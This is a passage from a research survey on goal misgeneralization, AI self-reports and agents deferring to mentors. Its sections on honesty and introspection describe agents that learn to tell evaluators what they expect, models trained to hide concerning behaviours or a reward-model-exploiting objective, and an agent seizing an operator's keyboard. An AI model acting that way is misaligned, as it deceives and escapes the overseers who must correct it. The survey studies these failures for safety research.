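The researchers then apply this to honesty, which they define as giving the answer that is most probable according to the agent's own beliefs. In one example, an engineer checks an agent's verdicts on whether pieces of code are correct. The agent could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer will think. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, both strategies earn the same reward, but they give different verdicts later on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. Training may therefore produce an agent that simulates its evaluator, even if all the feedback was right. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the agent can learn to predict them, then under the paper's assumptions every agent that earns the most reward is dishonest.

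These theorems cover questions about the environment, but the reasoning seems to apply to questions about an agent's own goal too. Designers who reward a CoinRun agent for stating its goal can observe only its behavior. On ordinary levels, they would probably accept "the coin" as an answer from an agent whose goal is to move right, and so reward a false report. If they instead grade its answers on levels where they can work out the goal correctly, the agent could still learn to state whatever goal its behavior suggests to them. Its answers would then differ from honest reports wherever their tests fail to reveal the goal, which is where the designers would most need honest reports.

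The result shows that training may produce a dishonest agent, but it doesn't estimate how likely this is. It applies only to training that is indifferent between all agents that do equally well. Real training has inductive biases, which might favor honest reporting or work against it. The proof also assumes that the agent and its developers share the same set of variables, which excludes agents that have no concept of a coin. Honesty is therefore not guaranteed even when the agent has the same concepts as its developers.

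Designers can still add training situations that separate the goals, as they did by moving the coin in 2% of levels. They can look for training methods with a known bias toward honesty, or accept evidence short of certainty. They can examine the network's internals as well as its behavior, and the researchers suggest feedback from interpretability methods for future work.

### Pretrained models and the examples that settle a task

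Optimists about this problem point to pretraining, the broad training on general data that comes before a model learns a particular task. Pretraining can supply features that the model would not learn from the task alone. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested whether pretraining also helps a classifier find the examples that would show which task is intended. In one dataset, the intended task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but 95% of the birds in the training data appeared against a matching background of water or land, so classifying the background was a good proxy for the intended task.

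The network first learned from a small labeled set. It then repeatedly selected the images on which it was least confident, received their labels, and trained again. A pretrained network selected mismatched images, such as a landbird on water, far more often than chance. This raised average accuracy by 11 percentage points over random selection, and the network needed only a fifth as many labels to match random selection's final accuracy. On three other datasets, random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels. Networks without pretraining gained nothing from selecting their own examples, and sometimes did worse.

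The difference probably comes from what the networks represented. Linear classifiers could separate the types of bird and background much better using the pretrained network's features. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that asked when it was unsure did worse than one that asked at random.

But the bird data was only partly ambiguous. In about one image in 20, the bird and background already didn't match, and some of the network's uncertainty may have come from those exceptions. The network also selected from a pool that included images that could distinguish the two tasks, while CoinRun's training levels had no such examples. The network only had to be uncertain about the right images, without representing "bird" and "background" as rival tasks.

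### Solving a task without being able to name it

Language models can also resolve ambiguity from examples in their input. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) tested this with a benchmark called AmbiBench. Each sentence has two features that could determine its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location. The model reads sentences labeled X or Y and has to label the next one without being told which feature matters.

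With up to 20 examples, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was more accurate than the human participants but less accurate than an ideal Bayesian learner. The standard davinci model, which was not trained on human feedback, did worse. It caught up after fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) with 272 ambiguous examples from other AmbiBench tasks. Fine-tuning on unambiguous versions of those examples brought no improvement, so the model seems to have learned to look for the deciding feature because the examples were ambiguous.

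The best models were much worse at describing the task than at doing it. Two of them were asked to name the relevant category after 20 examples. They sometimes identified religious leaders and proper nouns but struggled with the other four categories. The test used only 10 or 20 answers per category, and newer models would probably do better. Still, it shows that a model can reliably follow one of two rules without being able to say which.

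The team also tried a practical task in which a model wrote commands to create online storage. The two examples it was given paired Japanese names with storage in Japan, so they didn't show whether the location should depend on the name. For new names, text-davinci-002 sometimes chose Japan and sometimes another region. It chose the latter far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. A user who checked a single command would have seen no sign that the model was following one of two possible rules.

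AmbiBench is easier than the CoinRun problem in one important way, because all the evidence about the task is in the model's input. A model that learned its goal during training, as in CoinRun, no longer has access to the training examples and must rely on what its weights retain from them.

### Models that describe their trained behavior

Some language models can describe tendencies they learned in training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to show particular tendencies, then asked the models about them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a model that had learned to make risky decisions described itself as "risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mentions a model trained on insecure code that could say that it writes insecure code. The training had included the behavior but no descriptions of it.

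Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the work in three settings. The share of answers that showed awareness of the trained behavior was 100% for risky decisions, 82–85% for insecure code, and 56–72% for a game in which the model tries to get a user to say a secret word.

They also found that adding a single fixed vector to the network's activations could produce these self-descriptions. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, and a vector from one setting produced self-aware answers in the other only 10–22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may adopt a persona for each context. On that view, a vector for "risk" could make both risky choices and the word "risky" more likely, without any part of the network examining the choices. *Emergent Introspective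 Awareness in Large Language Models* draws on similar evidence but attributes the self-descriptions at least partly to an introspective mechanism.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, which comes closest to testing whether a model can report a learned goal. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights on the options' attributes. The models could then report these weights accurately without observing their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate. A flight-booking assistant with this ability could have told Alice that it favored expensive flights, and she could have corrected it before it booked one.

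In these experiments, however, the training examples determined the tendency that the models described, so a model could describe it correctly by picking up what its examples had in common. If the examples fit two goals, the same process might produce a description of both goals, or of only the more obvious one, regardless of which goal the model would actually pursue.

### How well self-reports predict behavior

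Pessimists argue that naming the rival goals is different from detecting which one a model has learned. Their best evidence comes from a 2026 paper by Blandfort and Pawar. *Strangers to Themselves* compared 12 models' predictions about their own behavior with their measured behavior in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured, for each of many school and university subjects, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The paper tested whether models could predict where such behavior would be more common.

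| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no more informative than asking it about AI agents in general. When given the questions, models predicted their own behavior only slightly better than they predicted other models' behavior (0.27 against 0.25). When given only a description, they estimated their own rate of harmful behavior to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of smaller models, although the data could not rule out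 a small improvement.

A model with a proxy goal that answered in this way would describe what a typical assistant does, with a bias toward good behavior. In CoinRun, the agent would tell its designers "I would get the coin", which is the goal they intended, even though it actually runs past the coin.

These findings probably conflict with the more favorable results partly because the researchers asked different questions. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned each model to have a strong, unusual tendency and asked the model to describe it, while Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked models without such fine-tuning how their behavior varied across many conditions. There is also evidence of real self-knowledge on narrower questions. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behavior better than other models did, even when the other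 models had been trained on records of that behavior.

Blandfort and Pawar tried similar training on four models and found narrow gains. The training also changed the behavior that the models were learning to predict, so their reports partly described their behavior before training. This complicates training an agent to state its goal, because the training could alter the goal.

Hidden behavior is even harder for a system to describe. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites earlier work showing that self-description is severely limited when a behavior appears only under a narrow trigger. A proxy goal may stay hidden in the same way.

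### Training models to report what they have learned

A model may have information about its goal and not report it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) suggests that designers can train the tendency to report separately from the knowledge itself. The study used 770 examples to fine-tune models to admit factual errors. The models then also admitted to hidden objectives when questioned, even when their instructions told them to keep the objective secret. But those objectives were written in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Disclosing a goal written there is easier for a model than detecting one in its weights.

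Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, studied goals and habits that models acquire in training. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a language model to have known behaviors, then trained one adapter, a small add-on to the network, to make each copy describe its own behavior. They tested the adapter on 56 other models that had concerning behaviors and had been trained not to disclose them. It produced a correct description at least once for 50 of these models. Most of the models therefore contained the information but were not disposed to report it.

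The adapter did less well at getting a model to report an underlying goal. One test model had learned 52 biases of a reward model, with the hidden objective of exploiting them. It reported 16 of these behaviors with the adapter and two without it, but it never reported that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that such adapters can reveal many behaviors without identifying their root cause. This is a serious gap for an agent with an ambiguous goal, because a reported behavior such as "I run right" fits several goals.

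The adapter's reports could also be wrong. In tests by Kutsyk and Zieliński on seven hidden behaviors, its rate of correct reports ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the behavior. For behaviors it never reported correctly, it usually invented one instead, and designers couldn't tell from a fluent report alone that it was false.

Their own method, called SAR, uses the network's internals more directly:

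1. Run the fine-tuned model on its training prompts and on neutral prompts, and take the average difference in its activations as the "behavior direction".
2. Train an adapter that keeps this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself.
3. Add a penalty that keeps the model describing the behavior in ordinary English. Otherwise a model that had learned to switch to French might simply answer in French.

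SAR detected all seven behaviors and roughly halved the rate of invented ones. Its reports also predicted broad misalignment that was not obvious from the training data, which is some of the best evidence that a report can reflect how a model generalized as well as what its training examples had in common. For instance, a dataset of false answers to trivia questions fits both a narrow habit of lying about trivia and a broader tendency to mislead people.

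Applying SAR to a goal like the one in CoinRun would be difficult. If a network represented both the coin and the wall, the average difference between training levels and neutral scenes would probably contain both, because they always appeared together. The resulting direction would not show which one drove the agent's behavior. A direct test would train many models on data that fits two goals, ask each model which goal it had learned, and compare the answers with its choices in situations that separate the goals. None of the self-report experiments above did this.

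Designers can still use a model's ability to name rival goals without relying on what it says about its own. A language model could read the training data, list the goals that fit it, and propose a situation in which those goals lead to different actions. The agent's behavior there would show which goal it pursues, provided that its actual goal is on the list and the designers can build the situation safely.

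## Deciding when a question is worth its cost

An agent that detects its own uncertainty still has to decide whether to interrupt someone. In the 1960s, decision theorists developed a measure for this called the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the agent's results if it gets the answer before acting. The agent should ask when this value outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

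### The value of an answer

Suppose an agent has two candidate goals, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that call for different actions. The right action scores 1 point and the wrong one scores −5, so acting on the more likely goal scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If a mentor first tells the agent which goal is right, it scores 1, so a question is worth up to 0.6. If the wrong action scores 0 instead, acting immediately scores 0.9 on average and a question is worth at most 0.1. An agent that loses 0.3 points for each question should therefore ask when a mistake scores −5 and act immediately when a mistake scores 0, although it is equally uncertain both times.

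In general, if the more likely goal has probability *p* and a mistake carries a penalty of *L*, a clear answer is worth (1 − *p*)(1 + *L*). The confidence below which the agent should ask therefore depends on *L*. If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.3, that threshold is 95% when *L* = 5 and 70% when *L* = 0.

A harmless fallback action limits how much an agent can gain by asking a question. If a mistake is worth −20, acting on the best guess is worth −1.1. An agent that can safely do nothing gets 0 instead, which reduces the value of asking from 2.1 to 1.

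Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the rule for any number of goals and actions. Let *b*(θ) be the probability of goal θ, and *U*(θ, *a*) the worth of action *a* if θ is the right goal. The best the agent can do without asking is

V(*b*) = maxₐ Σ_θ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*)

A question *q* may get various answers *y*, each of which changes the probabilities to *b*_y. The value of the question is

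VoI(*q*) = Σ_y P(*y* | *q*) V(*b*_y) − V(*b*)

The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, and acts once no question is worth its cost.

This value is never negative, because the agent could always ignore the answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) give the standard proof in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. For a fixed action, expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so the maximum over actions is convex. The probabilities after an answer average out to the current ones, so, by Jensen's inequality, the average maximum after an answer is at least as high as the current maximum. The proof assumes that the agent correctly predicts how likely each answer is.

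A question is worth nothing if no answer would change what the agent does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the same point. The KWIK enumeration algorithm also skips such questions, but it asks whenever its candidate hypotheses give different predictions. In effect, it assumes that no mistake is tolerable and that asking has no downside.

An answer may also help with later actions. In the example, if mistakes carry no penalty, the answer is worth 0.1, which doesn't justify a cost of 0.3. Asking is justified, however, if the same doubt would otherwise come up on four or more levels. An agent that considers only its next action will therefore ask too rarely.

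### Estimating the value with a language model

Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these quantities. The model assigns probabilities to the possible goals, simulates the answers to each question, and re-estimates the probabilities after each simulated answer. In one test, based on 20 Questions, identifying one of 100 animals was worth 1 point and diagnosing one of 15 diseases was worth 10. Each question took 0.05 points off the score in both tasks. Their agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an agent that used a confidence threshold had stopped.

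The table shows scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash at different question costs. The alternatives included never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until confidence reached a threshold. The researchers tuned them separately for each cost.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
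| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

If the model's probabilities were exact, the rule would do at least as well on average as never asking. It did worse at the highest question cost, which suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. The model's probabilities were also less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

REVOIR, a system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, also considers that the user may correct the agent after it acts. Suppose the more likely goal has probability 0.9, mistakes are harmless, and a correction takes the user as much effort as an answer. Acting first then requires this effort one time in ten, while asking first requires it every time. In a test on ambiguous questions with a small Llama model, letting the simulated user make corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections for REVOIR but increased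 it for every other method. In simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

Designers still have to set the cost of a question, which depends on what else the mentor could be doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one mentor's attention. An agent that searches for missing information itself leaves the mentor free to help with other tasks, and an agent that asks can keep working while it waits. Lin and colleagues argue that whether intervening would change the outcome matters more than how likely the agent is to fail. An agent that will fail whatever the mentor says has little reason to ask.

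### Chow's rule

If every mistake is equally bad and every request for help is equally burdensome, the value of information reduces to a confidence threshold. C. K. Chow studied this case in 1957 and 1970 for classifiers that can reject an input, meaning they decline to label it. The penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a correct one and *c* for a rejection. If the most likely label has probability *p*, giving it has an average penalty of 1 − *p*, so the classifier should reject when 1 − *p* is at least *c*.

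*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2. The classifier answers "positive" if the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and otherwise rejects. It doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 0.88 from one of 0.96, because both are above the threshold. With a rejection cost above 0.5, rejecting would never be worthwhile, because the more probable of the two labels is right at least half the time.

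Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that the rule is unsuitable when a model estimates its confidence from data, as neural networks do. According to *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri went further in 2016, arguing that confidence thresholds are generally suboptimal unless the classifier is the best possible one. They proposed training a separate function to decide when to reject. A CoinRun agent that gives "run right" a probability of 0.99 as it passes the coin would ask under Chow's rule only if the cost of asking were close to zero.

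### Learning where the mentor is better

Chow's rule also treats every handover as equally good, but whoever takes over will be better at some decisions than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer" to account for this. In one of its examples, a model is unreliable at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

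Their method replaces the constant cost of rejection with the mentor's own loss. Training minimizes

Σᵢ [(1 − *s*ᵢ) × model's loss on case *i* + *s*ᵢ × mentor's loss on case *i*]

where *s*ᵢ is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it decides. If the mentor's loss is the same on every case, this is equivalent to ordinary rejection.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when all mistakes are equally bad: defer when the mentor is at least as likely to be right as the model. This can be the opposite of what Chow's rule recommends:

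| Model is right | Mentor is right | Chow's rule, rejection cost 0.2 | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 50% of the time | Defer | Model decides |
| 90% of the time | 99% of the time | Model decides | Defer |

If consulting the mentor has a cost, the rule subtracts it from the mentor's value before comparing that value with the model's. At a cost of 0.05, the model in the bottom row should still defer, because the mentor's value after the subtraction is 0.94 and the model's is 0.90.

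To learn this rule, Mozannar and Sontag give a classifier one extra output, "defer", and train it on cases that include the mentor's decision. The loss on each case is −log P(correct label), plus −log P(defer) if the mentor was right. Learning to classify and defer together lets the classifier concentrate on cases the mentor gets wrong. In a test with small photographs of ten kinds of object, a simulated mentor was perfect on five kinds and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the jointly trained system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% when separate networks estimated the reliability of the classifier and the mentor. Later work, including *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), extends the approach to several mentors.

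Madras and colleagues also tested a simulated mentor that was less accurate overall than the model but had extra information. The two together still did better than either alone, because the model learned to defer mostly on groups of people for whom the mentor was reliable.

Learning to defer requires examples in which the mentor does better than the model. On CoinRun's training levels, an agent that runs right and a mentor that heads for the coin both succeed, so these levels can't teach the agent to defer when the coin is somewhere else. The successful "skyline" policies learned when to defer only because they trained on levels where the coin had been moved.

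### Learned deferral against uncertainty thresholds

A learned rule for deferring can also learn a proxy. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods with five uncertainty thresholds on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. For the images a model did not defer, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on diseased eyes and its accuracy on healthy eyes. If the model defers the images it would get wrong, its balanced accuracy should rise as it defers more.

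As both learned methods deferred more images, their accuracy rose at first and then fell, one after deferring about 15% of images and the other after about 40%. One method had learned to defer mostly images of diseased eyes, whether or not it would have classified them correctly, probably because disease was a good predictor of its mistakes. When it deferred nothing, it was right on 98% of healthy eyes but only 44% of diseased ones.

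Three of the uncertainty methods improved steadily as they deferred more images, including the simplest, which used only the network's output probabilities, but dropout got worse. SWAG, which estimates a distribution over the network's weights from the path they take during training, performed best both overall and when the researchers blurred the images or added noise. On noisy images, the method with the shortcut deferred mainly those it would have classified correctly.

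Wundram and Baumgartner suggest that uncertainty estimates avoid such shortcuts because training does not optimize them for deferral. However, they tested only two learned methods on one dataset. The thresholds were also hard to set, and a small change sometimes made a model defer every image. No method classified photographs from a different camera well enough for a meaningful comparison.

### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

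Conformal prediction sets the threshold from data so that a system succeeds at a rate the user chooses. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. In their main example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

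1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. Beforehand, people label the correct option in a set of calibration scenarios, such as 400. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option.
4. For a success rate of 85%, the system sorts the 400 scores from low to high and takes the 341st, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341.
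5. In a new scenario, it keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus that score.
6. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the 341st score is 0.8, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.2 to remain. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.05, the robot takes the plastic bowl.

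The guarantee holds because, if the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 calibration scenarios, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 401. Its score therefore has at least a 341/401 chance, or 85%, of being no higher than the 341st calibration score, in which case the set contains the correct option. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

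KnowNo works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. With GPT-3.5, a less suitable model, it still met its target for correct plans but asked in 86% of trials instead of 67%. For multi-step tasks, KnowNo scores the whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step.

The table gives results from two experiments with real robots. The target was 75% for sorting toy food and 85% in the kitchen. "Simple Set" adds options, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities reach a chosen total. Ren and colleagues set that total so that Simple Set would match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

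| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting toy food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting toy food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

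KnowNo achieved the same success while asking less often, though it still asked in most trials. In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because the guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its physical execution. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers faithfully.

The most important assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new scenario could have appeared anywhere among the calibration scenarios without changing their joint probability. If designers calibrated a CoinRun agent on its training levels, levels with a moved coin would violate this assumption, and the guarantee would not cover them. In the training levels, "run right" would be the correct option nearly every time and would have a probability near 1. The threshold would be so high that only "run right" remained, and the agent would run past a moved coin without asking.

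A success rate also doesn't account for the stakes. Putting a metal bowl in a microwave might start a fire, while bringing the wrong soda does little harm, but each counts as one failure. Dong and colleagues make this criticism of methods based on uncertainty, including KnowNo. Users can choose different success rates for different tasks, but they have to know the stakes beforehand. Wundram and Baumgartner mention a later variant by Fang and colleagues that applies conformal prediction to the decision to defer, so the prediction set represents uncertainty about whether to hand over the case.

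### Choosing which question to ask

An agent that has good reason to ask can still waste its questions. Soares's hypothetical learner spends a week asking about wind patterns before it asks whether the happy human shapes need brains. Choosing questions by expected information gain, a common method, can produce this behavior because it favors the question that is expected to reduce entropy most, regardless of what the agent will do with the answer.

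Suppose the learner gives a 50% chance that people care about wind patterns and only a 10% chance that human shapes need brains. None of its possible plans would affect the wind, but the right choice about brains is worth 1 and the wrong one costs 5, as in the earlier example:

| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Do wind patterns matter? | 1 bit | 0 |
| Do the shapes need brains? | 0.47 bits | 0.6 |

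A learner that chooses questions by information gain asks about the wind first, and there may be thousands of other facts about which it is equally unsure. If it chooses by the value of information instead, it starts with brains and never asks about the wind.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their rule, in which the agent's only reward is certainty about what the user wants. They compared the two in the test with ambiguous questions. With the most generous allowance for long messages, the version that maximized information asked 9.1 questions per conversation and scored 0.536 for correctness, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. The difference in correctness is small, so the main benefit was fewer questions.

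Neither method can consider every possible question. REVOIR has a language model propose five interpretations of the request and five questions. This probably excludes most questions as irrelevant as the one about wind, but it could also exclude an important one.

The agent also needs to know how bad each mistake would be, which it may not have learned in training. The game CoinRun gives zero points for missing the coin, so an agent that took its training reward literally would treat a mistake as harmless and ask less than its designers might want.

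The calculation also depends on which goals the agent considers possible. If the learner assigns zero probability to brains mattering, it will calculate that the question is worth nothing, however serious a mistake would be. A CoinRun agent that is certain its goal is to run right would likewise find no value in asking about the coin.

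## Proofs about learners that can ask a mentor

Some mistakes are so serious that an agent must not make them even once, so it can't learn to avoid them by trial and error. Researchers have designed learners that ask a mentor instead, and have proved limits on how often these learners ask and how much worse they perform than the mentor.

### Why ordinary guarantees fail

Learning theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, which is the total reward a reference policy would have earned minus the total the learner earned. The reference policy is often the best possible one, but it can be a mentor's. A learner usually counts as successful if its average regret per time step approaches zero. For example, if its regret after *T* steps is √*T*, then after 10,000 steps it has earned 100 points less than the reference policy would have, or 0.01 per step. Because regret is averaged over all steps,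 early mistakes matter less the longer the learner acts well.

This reasoning fails when a mistake is permanent. Kosoy (2019) gives a simple example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. In one environment, an agent earns 1 point per step as long as it takes action *a*, but if it ever takes action *b*, it enters a trap and earns nothing from then on. In another environment, the two actions have the opposite effects. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking the trap. Every algorithm therefore does badly in at least one of the two, with regret that grows in proportion to the length of the run.

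Most theoretical work avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that its environment regularly resets. Another approach compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position. An agent in a trap then counts as successful, because no policy could do better from there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behavior by this standard in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so unless its environment offers nearly maximal reward forever, it will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They call this loss incapacitation because any capable agent in the real world has some way to destroy itself.

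A mentor lets the agent learn which action is safe without trying it. In Kosoy's example, an agent could watch a mentor that avoids traps and copy its action.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that plans for the worst case it considers plausible. It has a collection of world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from the agent's history and next action. It also has a collection of models of the mentor. At each time step, the agent does the following:

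1. It ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share β of its belief, such as 95%.
2. It works out the lowest expected reward of each policy in any of these models and chooses the policy for which this worst case is best.
3. It randomly draws one world-model and one mentor-model according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world.
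4. It defers for one step if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Otherwise it acts by itself.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut or a longer route, and its three world-models predict these rewards:

| World-model | Probability | Reward for shortcut | Reward for long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut is clear | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
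| The shortcut is slow | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The shortcut collapses | 0.10 | 0 | 0.6 |

If β is 0.85, the robot keeps the top two models and prefers the shortcut, whose worst case is 0.7. If β is 0.95, it keeps all three and prefers the long route. The robot might then draw a pair of models in which the mentor takes a clear shortcut and earns 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the robot's worst case. If the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the robot defers in 15% of such cases.

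Cohen and Hutter proved three results, assuming that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models. In the limit, the agent's policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's. The probability that the agent defers approaches zero. And if β is close enough to 1, the agent is very unlikely ever to cause an event that has never happened before, though the mentor still can.

The last result applies even to disasters that the designers have not thought of or can't define. Its proof uses a pessimistic copy of the true world-model, which makes the same predictions until the disaster happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, every observation fits both models equally well, so the copy remains among the models the agent considers, provided that β is high enough. Any policy that would immediately cause the disaster then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent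 chooses a policy with a higher worst-case value if there is one, and otherwise defers to the mentor.

The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) / *w*, where *w* is the prior probability of the pessimistic copy. If *w* is one in a million, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% requires 1 − β to be at most one in a hundred million. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while before the agent takes over, which could make the true model much more probable by then.

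The agent can still do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 point and one worth half a point. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, since both actions have a precedent. But the results about performance and deferring describe only the agent's behavior in the limit, so they don't show how long it takes to match its mentor.

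Cohen and Hutter also discuss an agent whose reward is ambiguous. An operator types the reward at a keyboard, and the agent's experience fits both a model in which reward is the number typed and one in which reward is the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that kept both models would see little value in this, because seizing the keyboard would not satisfy the operator. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument and do not claim that it settles the matter.

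By the same reasoning, if a CoinRun agent kept both "coin" and "right wall" as explanations of its reward, running past the coin would have a worst-case value of zero. If no policy could earn reward under both explanations, every policy would have a worst-case value of zero and the agent would defer to the mentor.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's agent can learn to do better than its mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. Its regret over a finite planning horizon has an upper limit. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both how actions change the environment and how the advisor behaves. The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and begins to follow the best policy under that hypothesis.

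The agent discards hypotheses whose probability becomes too low. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, and defers to the advisor if not. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, so an action that passes this check is safe whichever remaining hypothesis is true.

The advisor must also take the best long-term action with at least some small probability, such as 1%. Even if the advisor is otherwise mediocre, the agent will approach the best possible performance. With a planning horizon of *h* steps, total regret grows at most like *h*^(3/4), and the number of times the agent defers grows at most like *h*^(1/4). If the horizon is 16 times longer, these limits rise by factors of 8 and 2, so the limit on regret per step halves.

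The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the limits get worse as the number of hypotheses grows. It also assumes the agent has the correct reward function.

### Imitating the mentor

An agent can also copy its mentor without modeling rewards. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps several probable models of the mentor. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the imitator defers to the mentor with the remaining probability.

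For example, suppose one model predicts that a CoinRun mentor will jump with probability 0.7 and run right with probability 0.3, while another predicts 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator jumps with probability 0.4, runs right with probability 0.3, and defers with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the models agreed exactly, it would never defer. KWIK learners act only where their hypotheses agree, and this method extends that idea to mentors who behave partly at random.

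Cohen and colleagues illustrated the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked the agent 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. It asked on about 1.5% of all time steps, or 4% of those on which a client needed a recommendation.

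The researchers proved that, with high probability, the imitator's behavior converges to the mentor's while it asks questions less and less often. They also proved that an event that would be extremely unlikely if the mentor were acting remains unlikely when the imitator acts. This matters for preventing disasters because the environment never resets, so one wrong action could change everything that follows.

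The proven limit on questions is very loose, however. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's lifetime is at most

|*A*| × (24/*w* + 12) / α³

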